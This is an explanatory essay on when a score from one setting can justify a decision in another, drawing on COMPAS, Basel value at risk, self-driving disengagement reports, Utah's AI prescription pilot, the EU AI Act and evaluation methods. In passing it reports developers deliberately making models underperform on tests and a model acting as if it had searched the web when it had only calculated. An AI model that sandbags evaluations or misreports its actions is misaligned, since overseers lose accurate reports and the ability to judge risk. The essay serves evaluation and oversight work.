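In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted much of this criticism. It noted that the tool was intended for corrections staff, and that a sentence also has to punish and deter, which a risk score doesn't help with. It called the tool a "poor fit" for deciding the length and severity of a sentence. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. They must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS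 score must also carry written cautions, among them that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that Wisconsin has not validated them.

The court still allowed the use, mainly because, it said, judges and corrections officers otherwise make many decisions on intuition, without tested facts, and it wanted them to have more information. Loomis had also been able to check the 21 answers about his history that appeared in the report. The trial judge said he would have given the same sentence without the scores, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would have had no complaint about the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

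That was enough to resolve the appeal, but it leaves the score's role unclear. The score is useful to a court only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and when it tips a close case against probation, it has helped decide whether someone goes to prison. The written cautions don't resolve this. A judge who reads that nobody has validated the scores in Wisconsin knows to be careful with a score of 8, but not whether the true risk is higher or lower than it suggests.

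The US Supreme Court declined to hear the Loomis case in 2017. In *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, equivant, the company behind COMPAS, presented the state court's ruling to customers as affirming the tool's use in sentencing, though it quoted the condition that courts observe the limitations. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) followed its headline with a line about the need for warning labels.

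### Value at risk in the Basel rules

Banks had a similar experience with value at risk, a measure they had invented for their own use. Around 1990, J.P. Morgan's chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, wanted one figure every afternoon for how much the bank might lose by the next day, and his staff came up with value at risk. If a bank's one-day value at risk is €10 million at the 99% level, the bank should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Managers could use the figure to compare trading desks and set limits on them, and a bad estimate would usually show up within months.

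In 1996 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, let banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate how much capital they had to hold against trading losses. The rules required a ten-day figure, which banks could calculate by multiplying their one-day figure by the square root of ten. Banks had to hold at least three times the ten-day figure's average over the past 60 days, or the latest figure if that was larger. A bank with a steady one-day figure of €10 million would need 10 × √10 × 3, or about €95 million.

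Supervisors checked the models by counting the days in the past year (250 trading days) on which a bank lost more than its model had predicted, and raised the multiplier if there were five or more. A correct model should have two or three such days. But the test is weak, because a model whose predictions are exceeded twice as often as they should be will still have four or fewer such days about 44% of the time.

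The committee had no evidence about what would happen once every large bank had to act on the measure. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, made this objection in a 2002 paper, *The Emperor Has No Clothes*. Unlike a weather forecast, a risk estimate can affect what it forecasts. Suppose ten banks hold the same bonds and the price falls sharply. Daily price movements are now larger, so each bank's value at risk doubles. Each has to hold twice as much capital or sell half its bonds. If they all sell, the price falls further and estimated risk rises again. Data from calm years don't show this effect because the banks weren't all selling then. Danielsson concluded that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it, and offered this as a corollary of Goodhart's law.

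The multiplier of three was supposed to leave room for error. For any symmetric distribution of gains and losses around zero, the chance of losing more than k standard deviations is at most 1/(2k²). Setting that to 1% gives k = 7.07, which is about three times the 2.33 that a bell curve gives. So the margin covers almost any shape of distribution if the bank has the right standard deviation, but in Danielsson's spiral the standard deviation itself jumps.

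He also showed that a bank could use options to lower its value at risk while making its worst losses bigger. In a simpler example, a bank sells insurance that earns it €10 million over the next ten days unless a disaster happens, in which case it loses €1 billion. If the chance of disaster is 0.8%, the bank makes money in 99.2% of cases, so its 99% value at risk is zero.

In 2007 and 2008, many banks' losses exceeded their models' predictions on far more than two or three days a year, and the capital they held against trading losses was much too small. In 2009 the committee added a second capital charge, which banks had to calculate from data for a period of market stress. In 2016 it replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. If losses follow a bell curve, the two measures are almost the same, at about 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. For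 the disaster insurance, expected shortfall is about €313 million.

The new measure closes that loophole, but banks that use similar models may still all sell at once. Calibrating it to a past crisis helps somewhat, because the figure then rises less when a new crisis begins. Supervisors kept value at risk for checking the models, because counting bad days is easier than verifying an average of rare losses. Canada and Japan adopted the new rules in 2024, but the European Union postponed them to 2027.

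### California's disengagement reports

Since 2014, companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads have had to record disengagements, which they report each year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. A disengagement happens when the technology fails or when the test driver has to take over for safety. There is much less agreement on what to count as a disengagement than there was on value at risk, which had a common definition.

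Engineers find disengagements useful because they can replay each one and look for the fault. Google's first report covered about 424,000 miles and 341 disengagements. The software detected a fault in 272 of them, and the driver stepped in for safety in the other 69. Google simulated those 69 and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13. The simulation results are much more informative about safety than the total of 341.

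Journalists and investors nevertheless used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. For 2019 Baidu came first with about 18,000 miles and Waymo second with about 13,200. Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles, with six disengagements, while Waymo had driven about 1.45 million with 110. At Waymo's rate, Baidu would have averaged about eight disengagements over that distance and would have had six or fewer 29% of the time. The ranking therefore couldn't establish which of the top two had the lower underlying rate.

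More miles wouldn't have made the companies' disengagement scores comparable, because they drove on different roads and each decided for itself which takeovers had been necessary for safety. Taking over early makes testing safer but worsens the score. Tesla classed its software as driver assistance, so the miles its customers drove with it didn't count. In 2020 Kyle Vogt, who ran the self-driving company Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial use.

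Cruise then did far better than Waymo on the measure, with about 96,000 miles per disengagement in 2022 against about 17,000. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck, and dragged her along the road. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. A count of how often drivers took over had little bearing on what the car would do without a driver, though one crash doesn't prove that Cruise was less safe than Waymo.

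Companies file these reports only for testing, not for the cars they run under a commercial deployment permit, which are the cars the public rides in. In April 2025 the department proposed to replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures that affect driving, and to collect data on events such as hard braking and stranded vehicles. Until a replacement takes effect, companies with testing permits must still file the annual report. The proposal should make companies' figures easier to compare, though companies will still have some choice about what counts as a failure.

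### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic runs an AI system that discusses symptoms with patients and can connect them to a doctor by video. In July 2025, the company released a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's top diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan aligned with the doctor's in 99.2%. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), company scientists wrote the paper and nobody reviewed it independently.

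Doctronic then used the study to seek approval for a different task, renewing existing prescriptions. Its proposal cites both figures as evidence that the AI makes decisions comparable to a clinician's. The proposal is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which officials and the company signed in October 2025. Medical Economics (2026) reported that state officials said the analysis helped inform their decision, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) wrote that the data had "impressed" the department responsible. It is unclear how much weight officials gave the figure compared with the safeguards.

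Urgent care and prescription renewal need different skills. An urgent-care patient arrives with a new complaint, and several diagnoses often lead to the same treatment, which is probably how the treatment plans could align in 99% of cases when the diagnoses matched in only 81%. When a patient wants a renewal, a doctor has already settled the diagnosis and the drug. The difficult part, which the study didn't measure, is noticing a reason to stop, such as a new side effect, an overdue blood test or an interaction with another medicine.

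Utah required further checks despite the 99.2% score. Under the agreement, a doctor must approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review renewals after they go to the pharmacy, and then they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Using a score from another setting is reasonable in the early phase, because the score only gets the company into a trial that tests the new task.

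The step from one phase to the next is weaker. The agreement lists measures such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The list has about 190 drugs, from blood thinners to vitamin C, so 250 patients might include only one or two on any given drug. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, describes a stricter check of 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would be much better evidence for the risky classes.

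The state later published results for the actual task. After five months, according to TechTarget, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information about the other 9%. The 91% isn't directly comparable with 99.2%, and a request for more information doesn't mean the renewal was dangerous. These requests only cause some delay while a doctor checks every case, but once the AI works alone, such patients will get drugs that a doctor would have asked about first.

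Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small, the doctors worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. It also said Doctronic had rated every disagreement between the AI and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower.

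In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the programme's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the programme was a controlled test and that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. Officials have since removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

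In October Utah added three more pilots, one of which lets AI issue first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). This time the state is bringing in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). They will need new evidence, because a good record on renewals comes from patients whose doctors had already chosen the drug.

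### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, comes closest of these rules to prohibiting companies from carrying a score from one setting into another. It ties a company's duties to a system's intended purpose, which is the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider of a high-risk system must choose measures and thresholds that suit this purpose before testing the system against them. It must also state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how it measured that accuracy.

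The Act also covers anyone who changes a system's purpose. A hospital that uses a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first has given it a high-risk purpose, and takes on the provider's duties. This puts the burden of proof on whoever reuses a system, much as the American testing Standards do for whoever reuses a score.

But a declared figure is only as informative as the test behind it, and providers have considerable freedom in choosing the test. The health company could declare 92% and attach the engineers' 500 questions. A regulator would have to know enough about the questions to object that they don't suit the purpose. The Act tells the European Commission to encourage better benchmarks for this. Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre expect benchmarks to inform these requirements, but *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, their paper, gives nine kinds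 of reasons to be cautious about benchmarks.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved most of them to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws moved to 2 August 2028. If EU law treats the health assistant as a medical device that needs outside assessment, its maker has until 2 August 2028 to comply.

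General-purpose models have no single purpose to test against, so the Act uses general measures for them. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also place a model in this class based on other criteria, including its benchmark results, size, autonomy and number of users.

A high score is sound evidence of ability, but a developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and benchmark results are obvious evidence to cite. The developer then benefits from a low score, and so from tests that don't draw out the model's full ability. The Joint Research Centre's review also cites research showing that developers can deliberately make a model underperform on tests. Marketing gives companies the opposite incentive, so a score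 on the same benchmark could be too high when used in advertising and too low when submitted to EU regulators.

Developers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out what this involves. Companies that sign it promise to run evaluations that others could reproduce and whose results hold outside the test environment. They must match in their elicitation what a realistic attacker could do, give the model the kind of tools it will have in use, and guard against models that hide their abilities. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless they can't find any or the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe.

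Under the exception for similar models, a company can reuse its assessment of an earlier model if the new one does no better on relevant light benchmarks, run with strong elicitation, and nothing else about it suggests more risk. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 has the same structure, and a long chain of such comparisons has the same weakness.

The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The legal duties behind it have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

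The phrase "state of the art" leaves much of its meaning to the people who write the evaluations, many of whom work for the regulated companies. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that companies and governments talk about AI evaluations as if they were technical standards. Subject experts normally agree on a standard through a recognised body. A single company may have built an AI evaluation for use in development, and a machine learning expert may have written it without help from anyone who knows about child safety or elections. Calling such an evaluation a standard gives it authority it hasn't earned. The code's requirement for outside evaluators addresses part of this problem, but the rest remains if those evaluators run a test the company wrote.

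US federal agencies have a more direct rule for the AI they use themselves. Ho and colleagues explain that, for high-impact systems, agencies must test in conditions that reflect real use before deployment, have a separate reviewer inside the agency look for gaps, and keep monitoring afterwards. The rule doesn't apply to private companies' own products.

### The case for a common measure

Officials who give up an imperfect score usually go back to judgement, which has errors of its own that are harder to see. The Wisconsin court made this point, and there is good evidence for it. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions in medicine and psychology with those of a formula. The formula did clearly better in 63 studies and about equally well in 65, and the experts did better in only 8.

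The evidence on COMPAS itself is less one-sided. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed short descriptions of defendants to people recruited online, who predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did. Both were right about two times in three. But unlike judges, the participants learned after each case whether they had been right. When Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 without that feedback, formulas did better than people.

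Judges who see a formula's predictions might not sentence better, even if the formula predicts better than they do. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied this in Virginia, where judges began to receive risk scores for people convicted of non-violent crimes. People with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell overall. Judges often overrode the scores of young defendants, whom the formula rated as high-risk but the judges considered less to blame. The Wisconsin court lacked a study of this kind, and the results suggest that it was too optimistic about the benefits of giving judges more information.

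A common number has other advantages that don't depend on accuracy. It lets outsiders compare how officials treat different people or firms, and it gives critics a specific claim to challenge. Danielsson could criticise value at risk because the Basel Committee had published the rule. If supervisors had set each bank's capital in private talks, he would have had much less to examine, and a bank with good connections might have had more influence on the result.

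So a crude measure can be the better choice, but the harm its errors do depends on how officials use it. The EU's computing threshold is very crude. It doesn't measure what a model can do, and a developer that trains more efficiently can stay below it. But a developer can calculate the number before training starts, and if a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the developer mostly just has to pay for some extra tests. The Basel rules, by contrast, used value at risk to set how much capital a bank needed, so when the figure was too low, the bank could run out of capital without having to pass any further test.

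## What must be shown before a score is reused

More testing is the usual remedy when a score doesn't fit a new decision, but some decisions can safely use the old score. The simplest is to reject a system.

### Rejecting a system on a low score

Suppose a clinic wants an assistant that works out children's doses from their weight, and the developer's published tests show that the model gets only 60% of simple multiplications right. The clinic can reject it, because an assistant that often multiplies wrong will get doses wrong. But a score of 99% wouldn't be enough to approve it, because a safe dose also depends on choosing the right drug and noticing, for example, that the child has kidney disease.

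A system can't complete a task that requires several abilities more often than it succeeds at the one it's worst at. Suppose an assistant multiplies correctly 99% of the time, picks the right drug 95% of the time and notices a reason for caution 80% of the time. It can't get all three right in more than 80% of cases, however its mistakes overlap. If the mistakes are independent, it will get all three right in about 75%. A low score on one necessary ability therefore gives a useful upper limit for the whole task, but a score of 99% leaves almost any success rate possible.

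A clinic that rejects a product over a low score has to be right that the product needs the ability tested. If the product passes every sum to an ordinary calculator, the model's own arithmetic hardly matters. The low score also has to reflect the model and not a faulty test, like the SWE-bench tasks whose tests rejected correct code. A clinic that rejects a good product can usually buy another, so it can accept more risk of error than someone judging a safety threshold.

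Companies also use quick tests to discard unpromising ideas. In *From More to Better*, Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026) drew on a discussion among researchers from universities and companies including Netflix, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They say a model for screening ideas only has to separate the promising ones from the rest, while evidence for a launch has to show how large the benefits and harms will be. They recommend checking a screening model by properly testing a random sample of the ideas it rejects. If a company discards 200 changes to its assistant, tests a random 20 of them and finds that none helps, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of the discarded changes would have helped.

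### Correcting for a different mix of cases

A buyer who wants to know more than whether to reject a system can sometimes work out what its score would have been on a different mix of cases. She multiplies the accuracy in each group of cases by that group's share in her own use, then adds the results:

expected accuracy = (share₁ × accuracy₁) + (share₂ × accuracy₂) + …

Suppose that 400 of the health assistant's 500 test questions were clear and 100 were vague, and that it answered 384 of the clear ones (96%) and 76 of the vague ones (76%) correctly. Its overall accuracy on the test is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 76%, or 92%. If only 30% of the public's questions are clear, its expected accuracy is 0.3 × 96% + 0.7 × 76%, or 82%.

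The corrected figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, up from about 2.4 for the original, because most of the public's questions are of the kind the engineers tested least. If they had tested 400 vague questions as well as the 400 clear ones, the margin would be about 3 points.

The company also has to know the mix of questions, which it can estimate by having staff sort a sample of real ones. If they sort 400 and find that 70% are vague, the true share could easily be 4 or 5 points higher or lower. An error of that size would change the expected accuracy by less than one point, so a rough estimate is often enough.

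The more serious assumption is that the assistant does as well on the public's vague questions as on the engineers'. An engineer imitating a frightened parent may still mention the child's age. The product and the marking scheme also have to be the same as in the test.

The method fails for kinds of case that nobody tested. Suppose 10% of the public send photographs of rashes, and the engineers tested only written questions. If the assistant answers 82% of them correctly, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 74% to 84%, and testing more written questions wouldn't narrow that range. The range for dangerous answers is too wide to be useful. If every answer about a photograph were dangerous, the overall rate would be at least 10%, which is 100 times the manager's limit of 1 in 1,000.

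Chou and colleagues give a similar example from programming. A company tests a coding agent for two weeks, mostly on routine debugging, but after release users start asking it to move whole programs to new systems. Reweighting the debugging results can't predict how well the agent will do this. Users also change how they work with a product. Some get better at writing prompts, and others give up after a bad start and don't return when the model improves. A company that corrects for the mix therefore has to remeasure it from time to time.

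### Borrowing another employer's evidence

American employers have long had rules about when they may rely on someone else's study of a hiring test. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), adopted by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies, require evidence that a test is valid if it has an adverse impact. A test has an adverse impact if it excludes people of one race, sex or ethnic group more than others. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's as evidence of this. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the ratio is 70%, so the employer would normally have to show that its test is valid for the job.

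An employer can borrow a study that links test scores to job performance if the study meets three conditions:

- It clearly shows that the test is valid.
- The workers in it do substantially the same major tasks as the employer's own, which the employer has to establish by analysing both jobs.
- It checks whether the test is fair to each group that makes up a significant part of the employer's labour market. An employer that can't do this check itself may use a study without one for the time being.

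Even then, the employer can't rely on the study if some other difference is likely to affect validity significantly.

The guidelines also bar employers from offering certain things in place of evidence, including the test's name and reputation, figures on how many others use it, testimonials and "all forms of promotional literature". By this standard, a clinic could not justify buying the health assistant on the grounds that 200 hospitals already use it and its maker is well known. The guidelines also warn that evidence strong enough to support a pass mark may not be enough to support a ranking. Residency programmes made this mistake when they used medical licensing scores to rank applicants.

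Most of this would also work for AI systems. A clinic that wanted to rely on another clinic's results could compare the patients, their questions and what staff do with the answers. It would also have to compare the products, because a model or its harness may have changed since the other clinic tested it, whereas a hiring test usually stays the same from one employer to the next.

These guidelines are losing their legal force. In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that they are unconstitutional because they push employers to consider race. OPM (2026), the agency that manages the federal civil service, then removed references to them from its regulations. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the Labor Department rescinded its version, effective 26 October. On 16 October the EEOC sent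 a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of its own version for White House review, and was aiming for it to take effect in January 2027. Until that rule takes effect, the EEOC's version still applies to private employers. The underlying statute will remain in any case, and it requires employers to show that a test with an adverse impact is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

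According to Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the Justice Department also objects to the burden of validation, complaining that the guidelines require between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study. It would require only that a practice be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and would presume that aptitude tests are related to the job. An employer could then rely on a test largely because of its type, which the guidelines forbid. The constitutional argument is about race and has no bearing on whether a study of one workplace describes another, but the complaint about burden applies to AI, where products change much faster than jobs.

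### New York City's pooled audits

New York City has a narrower rule for software that scores or ranks job applicants. Under a law enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor compares selection rates between groups, but the law sets no pass mark. An employer can rely on an audit that uses other employers' data only if the employer also gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool.

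A pooled result may not describe every firm that contributed data to it. Suppose a large firm and a small one pool their records. The large firm's tool selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The small firm's tool selects 50 of 100 men but only 30 of 100 women. In the pooled data, the tool selects 50% of men and 48% of women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 96%. The small firm can publish that figure even though its own ratio is 60%. The auditor could prevent this by reporting each firm separately, though the results for small firms would be less certain.

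The law also doesn't require evidence that the tool picks better workers, and applicants may not see an audit. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators had checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers, so the count doesn't show how many employers broke the law.

### The FDA's context of use

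The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts from the decision instead of the score. In January 2025 it published draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance doesn't cover health assistants for the public, and FDA guidance generally doesn't bind companies even in its final form. But its method would work for many other decisions:

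1. State the question that the company wants to answer.
2. Define the model's context of use, meaning exactly what the model will do and what other evidence will inform the same decision.
3. Rate the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan tests that are as demanding as the risk requires.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
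7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this context of use.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so trial participants have had to stay in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model alone would make that choice and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks whether a factory has filled vials to the right level, but the company also measures a sample of vials from each batch. The company relies less on the model, so the risk is lower, even though a badly filled vial could still do harm.

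If the tests fall short at the last step, the company can collect more evidence, improve the model, or change the decision. With the same model and score, the manager of the health assistant might have too little evidence to let it give dosing advice to parents, but enough to let it draft answers for a nurse who checks every dose and has time to do so properly.

### Writing down what a score is for

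A buyer often can't follow steps like these, because she doesn't know what the original evaluators were trying to find out or what her own organisation needs. Several groups have proposed ways to record both.

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) approaches the problem from the buyer's side, using the example of a publicly owned rail operator that wants an AI tool to rank applicants for jobs as rail controllers. The people who would use the tool or answer for its results say what they want to know, such as whether it saves time or creates rework, or whether it shifts blame onto frontline staff. An evaluation team turns each concern into something it can observe and records these in a "Context Brief". The brief also lists the main uncertainties and distinguishes between questions the team can answer by examining the tool's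 outputs and those that require watching people at work.

Recruiters may favour the applicants at the top of the tool's list just because they see them first. Even if the tool's maker reported an excellent score for predicting job success, the rail operator would not know how the list affects its recruiters. With a brief, the operator could see which of its questions it can answer from the score and which need a new test. The rail operator is hypothetical, so this example can't show that organisations with a brief make better decisions.

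Evaluators can use the questionnaire by Bordes and colleagues to record what an evaluation is for and how it works. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) try not to rely on forms that people rarely fill in. Their system gathers public information about models, benchmarks and test runs, and warns readers about gaps. Koyejo, whose essay proposed the idea of migration, is a co-author.

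Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure, the reports left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 51.9% of the groups where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. A developer may still have the missing settings on file, but a buyer can't use them to judge whether a score applies to her.

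NIST, the US standards agency, has published two drafts on AI evaluation. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduced the first, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers defining the objective, choosing a benchmark, running the test and reporting the results. NIST says that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, but that they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents the second draft, a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own aims. Comments on it closed on 6 October.

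Evaluation Cards are already in operation, while context specification is a proposal and both NIST documents came out as drafts. The audit by Reuel and colleagues is good evidence that public reports leave out information readers need, but it doesn't show that buyers with fuller reports choose better products. Researchers could test this by giving some buyers a completed card and others only the score, then comparing how well their choices worked out.

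Retesting has a stronger record of exposing borrowed scores that don't hold, as the external validation of Epic's sepsis model did.

### Tests built from real usage

A company that already has users can take test cases from their past conversations. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method that removes identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations, deletes the last reply, and has a new model write a replacement. The mix of cases then matches recent use without reweighting, and the new model sees fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI used the method to find a model that was using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer.

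These tests still differ from real use. Everything before the last reply comes from a conversation with an older model, and a user who had been talking to the new one might have asked something else. Nobody reads the new reply, so the tests can't show what a person would do after reading it. They also contain no examples of uses that only the new model makes possible.

A company can check how well such a test works by predicting a failure rate before release and measuring it afterwards. Suppose a model gives 20 dangerous answers in 50,000 replayed conversations and 30 in the first 50,000 real ones. The real rate is 50% higher, but two samples from the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much about one time in six. If the real count were 60, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap, and the company would have to find out what the test had missed. Outsiders have more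 reason to trust a test whose past predictions have been close, especially if someone other than the company counted the failures.

Chou and colleagues apply the same standard to simulated users, and want companies to check the simulations against experiments whose results could not have been in the model's training data. In one study they cite, language models that imitate particular people, called "digital twins", predicted individuals' answers better than random guessing but reproduced only some of the patterns in experiments with real people. A twin that predicts what a patient will say may therefore be a poor guide to how the patient would react to a new assistant.

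Companies can also test a new model in the background by giving it the same live questions as the current model and showing users only the current model's answers. These "shadow" tests allow a direct comparison on current questions without exposing users to dangerous answers from the new model. Like replayed conversations, though, they can't show how people respond to the new model.

### How much new evidence is enough

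Developers can object that nobody has time to validate a score again for every use. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1, while the Oxford trial of medical assistants took nearly eight weeks just to collect its answers. If the health assistant would prevent harm, the delay also hurts users, who are left with whatever they use now until testing ends.

This is a good reason not to run a full trial for every change, but many changes don't need one. Leaving out false alarms, a test is worth running if

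chance of a serious problem × chance that the test finds it × loss avoided > cost of the test and the delay.

Suppose a clinic thinks there is a 10% chance that a product is unsuitable, which would cost it £200,000, and a local test would detect the problem 80% of the time. The test is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × £200,000, or £16,000, so the clinic should run it if it costs £5,000 in total. If the clinic could undo the purchase within a day for £1,000, the test would be worth only £80. A company that counts only its own losses will test too little when its users bear most of the harm, which is a reason for regulators to set minimum requirements.

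The next table gives rough judgements about how much evidence four changes to the health assistant would need:

| Change | What could go wrong | Evidence that might be enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording its greeting | Some users dislike it until the company changes it back | The old results and a quick check for faults |
| Offering it to staff at a similar clinic | Wrong answers that staff can usually correct | The old results corrected for the new mix, and a few hundred local questions |
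| Letting it answer parents' questions about doses | Serious harm to a child | Thousands of dose questions marked by doctors, and a trial of what parents do with the answers |
| Letting it renew prescriptions alone | Serious harm that may go unnoticed for months | A new study of renewals by independent testers, with doctors approving each one until they know the failure rate |

Average scores shouldn't decide the last two cases. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to name the failures that are unacceptable no matter how well a system performs overall. If one turns up in testing, the developer has to fix it and test again. For less serious failures, where an absolute limit is hard to set, the institute suggests comparing the system with an earlier version, with people doing the same work or with similar products.

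Some methods also reduce the work needed to gather new evidence. Prediction-powered inference, which Chou and colleagues describe, combines many automatic judgements with a smaller number of careful ones. Suppose an AI marker grades 10,000 real answers and passes 90% of them. Doctors then mark 400 of these answers, chosen at random. The AI marker passed 364 of the 400 (91%). The doctors reject 12 of those 364 and agree with the AI marker on all the other answers, so they pass 352 (88%). The AI marker is therefore about 3 points too lenient, and the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 87%. The margin of error is about 1.8 points, compared with 3.2 for the doctors' 400 marks alone. This works because the doctors check a random sample of the same answers. If they had checked only easy questions, the correction could be badly wrong for the rest.

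### What a staged release can replace

In a staged release, a company gives a product to a small group first and offers it to more people if the results are good. This is often the best way to learn about ordinary quality, because the people, their questions and the software are all real. If an AI assistant's answers confuse users or they abandon it, the company will probably find out within days and can easily withdraw it.

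Live use is a worse way to learn about rare and serious harm than testing before release. Suppose the assistant gives 2 dangerous answers per 1,000, twice the manager's limit. The first 1,000 answers have about a 14% chance of including no dangerous ones. Over the roughly 3,000 answers needed to check the limit, the assistant would give real people 6 dangerous answers on average. The company could have found most of them beforehand by having doctors mark the assistant's answers to old questions.

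In a small release, the company also learns only of harm that somebody notices. If one harmed user in ten complains, 3,000 answers without a complaint show only that the rate of dangerous answers is below about 1%, which is ten times the limit. Long-term harm may not appear until after the full release. Doctors who check every case, as in the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot, can catch dangerous mistakes before patients act on them. But the results then measure the AI and the doctors together, so the company still has to estimate what would happen without the doctors.

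The Uniform Guidelines sensibly let an employer continue using a test before its evidence is complete, if the employer already has substantial evidence of validity and, where feasible, is running a study to supply the rest within a reasonable time. If the study doesn't support the test, the employer can't use this provision as a defence. A similar rule for AI would let a clinic use a product with good results from elsewhere while the clinic collected its own, but a leaderboard position and a promise to watch for problems would not be enough to start.

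Staged release depends on being able to withdraw the model. A company can switch off an assistant that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. Evidence about the worst uses of a downloadable model therefore has to come before the first download.
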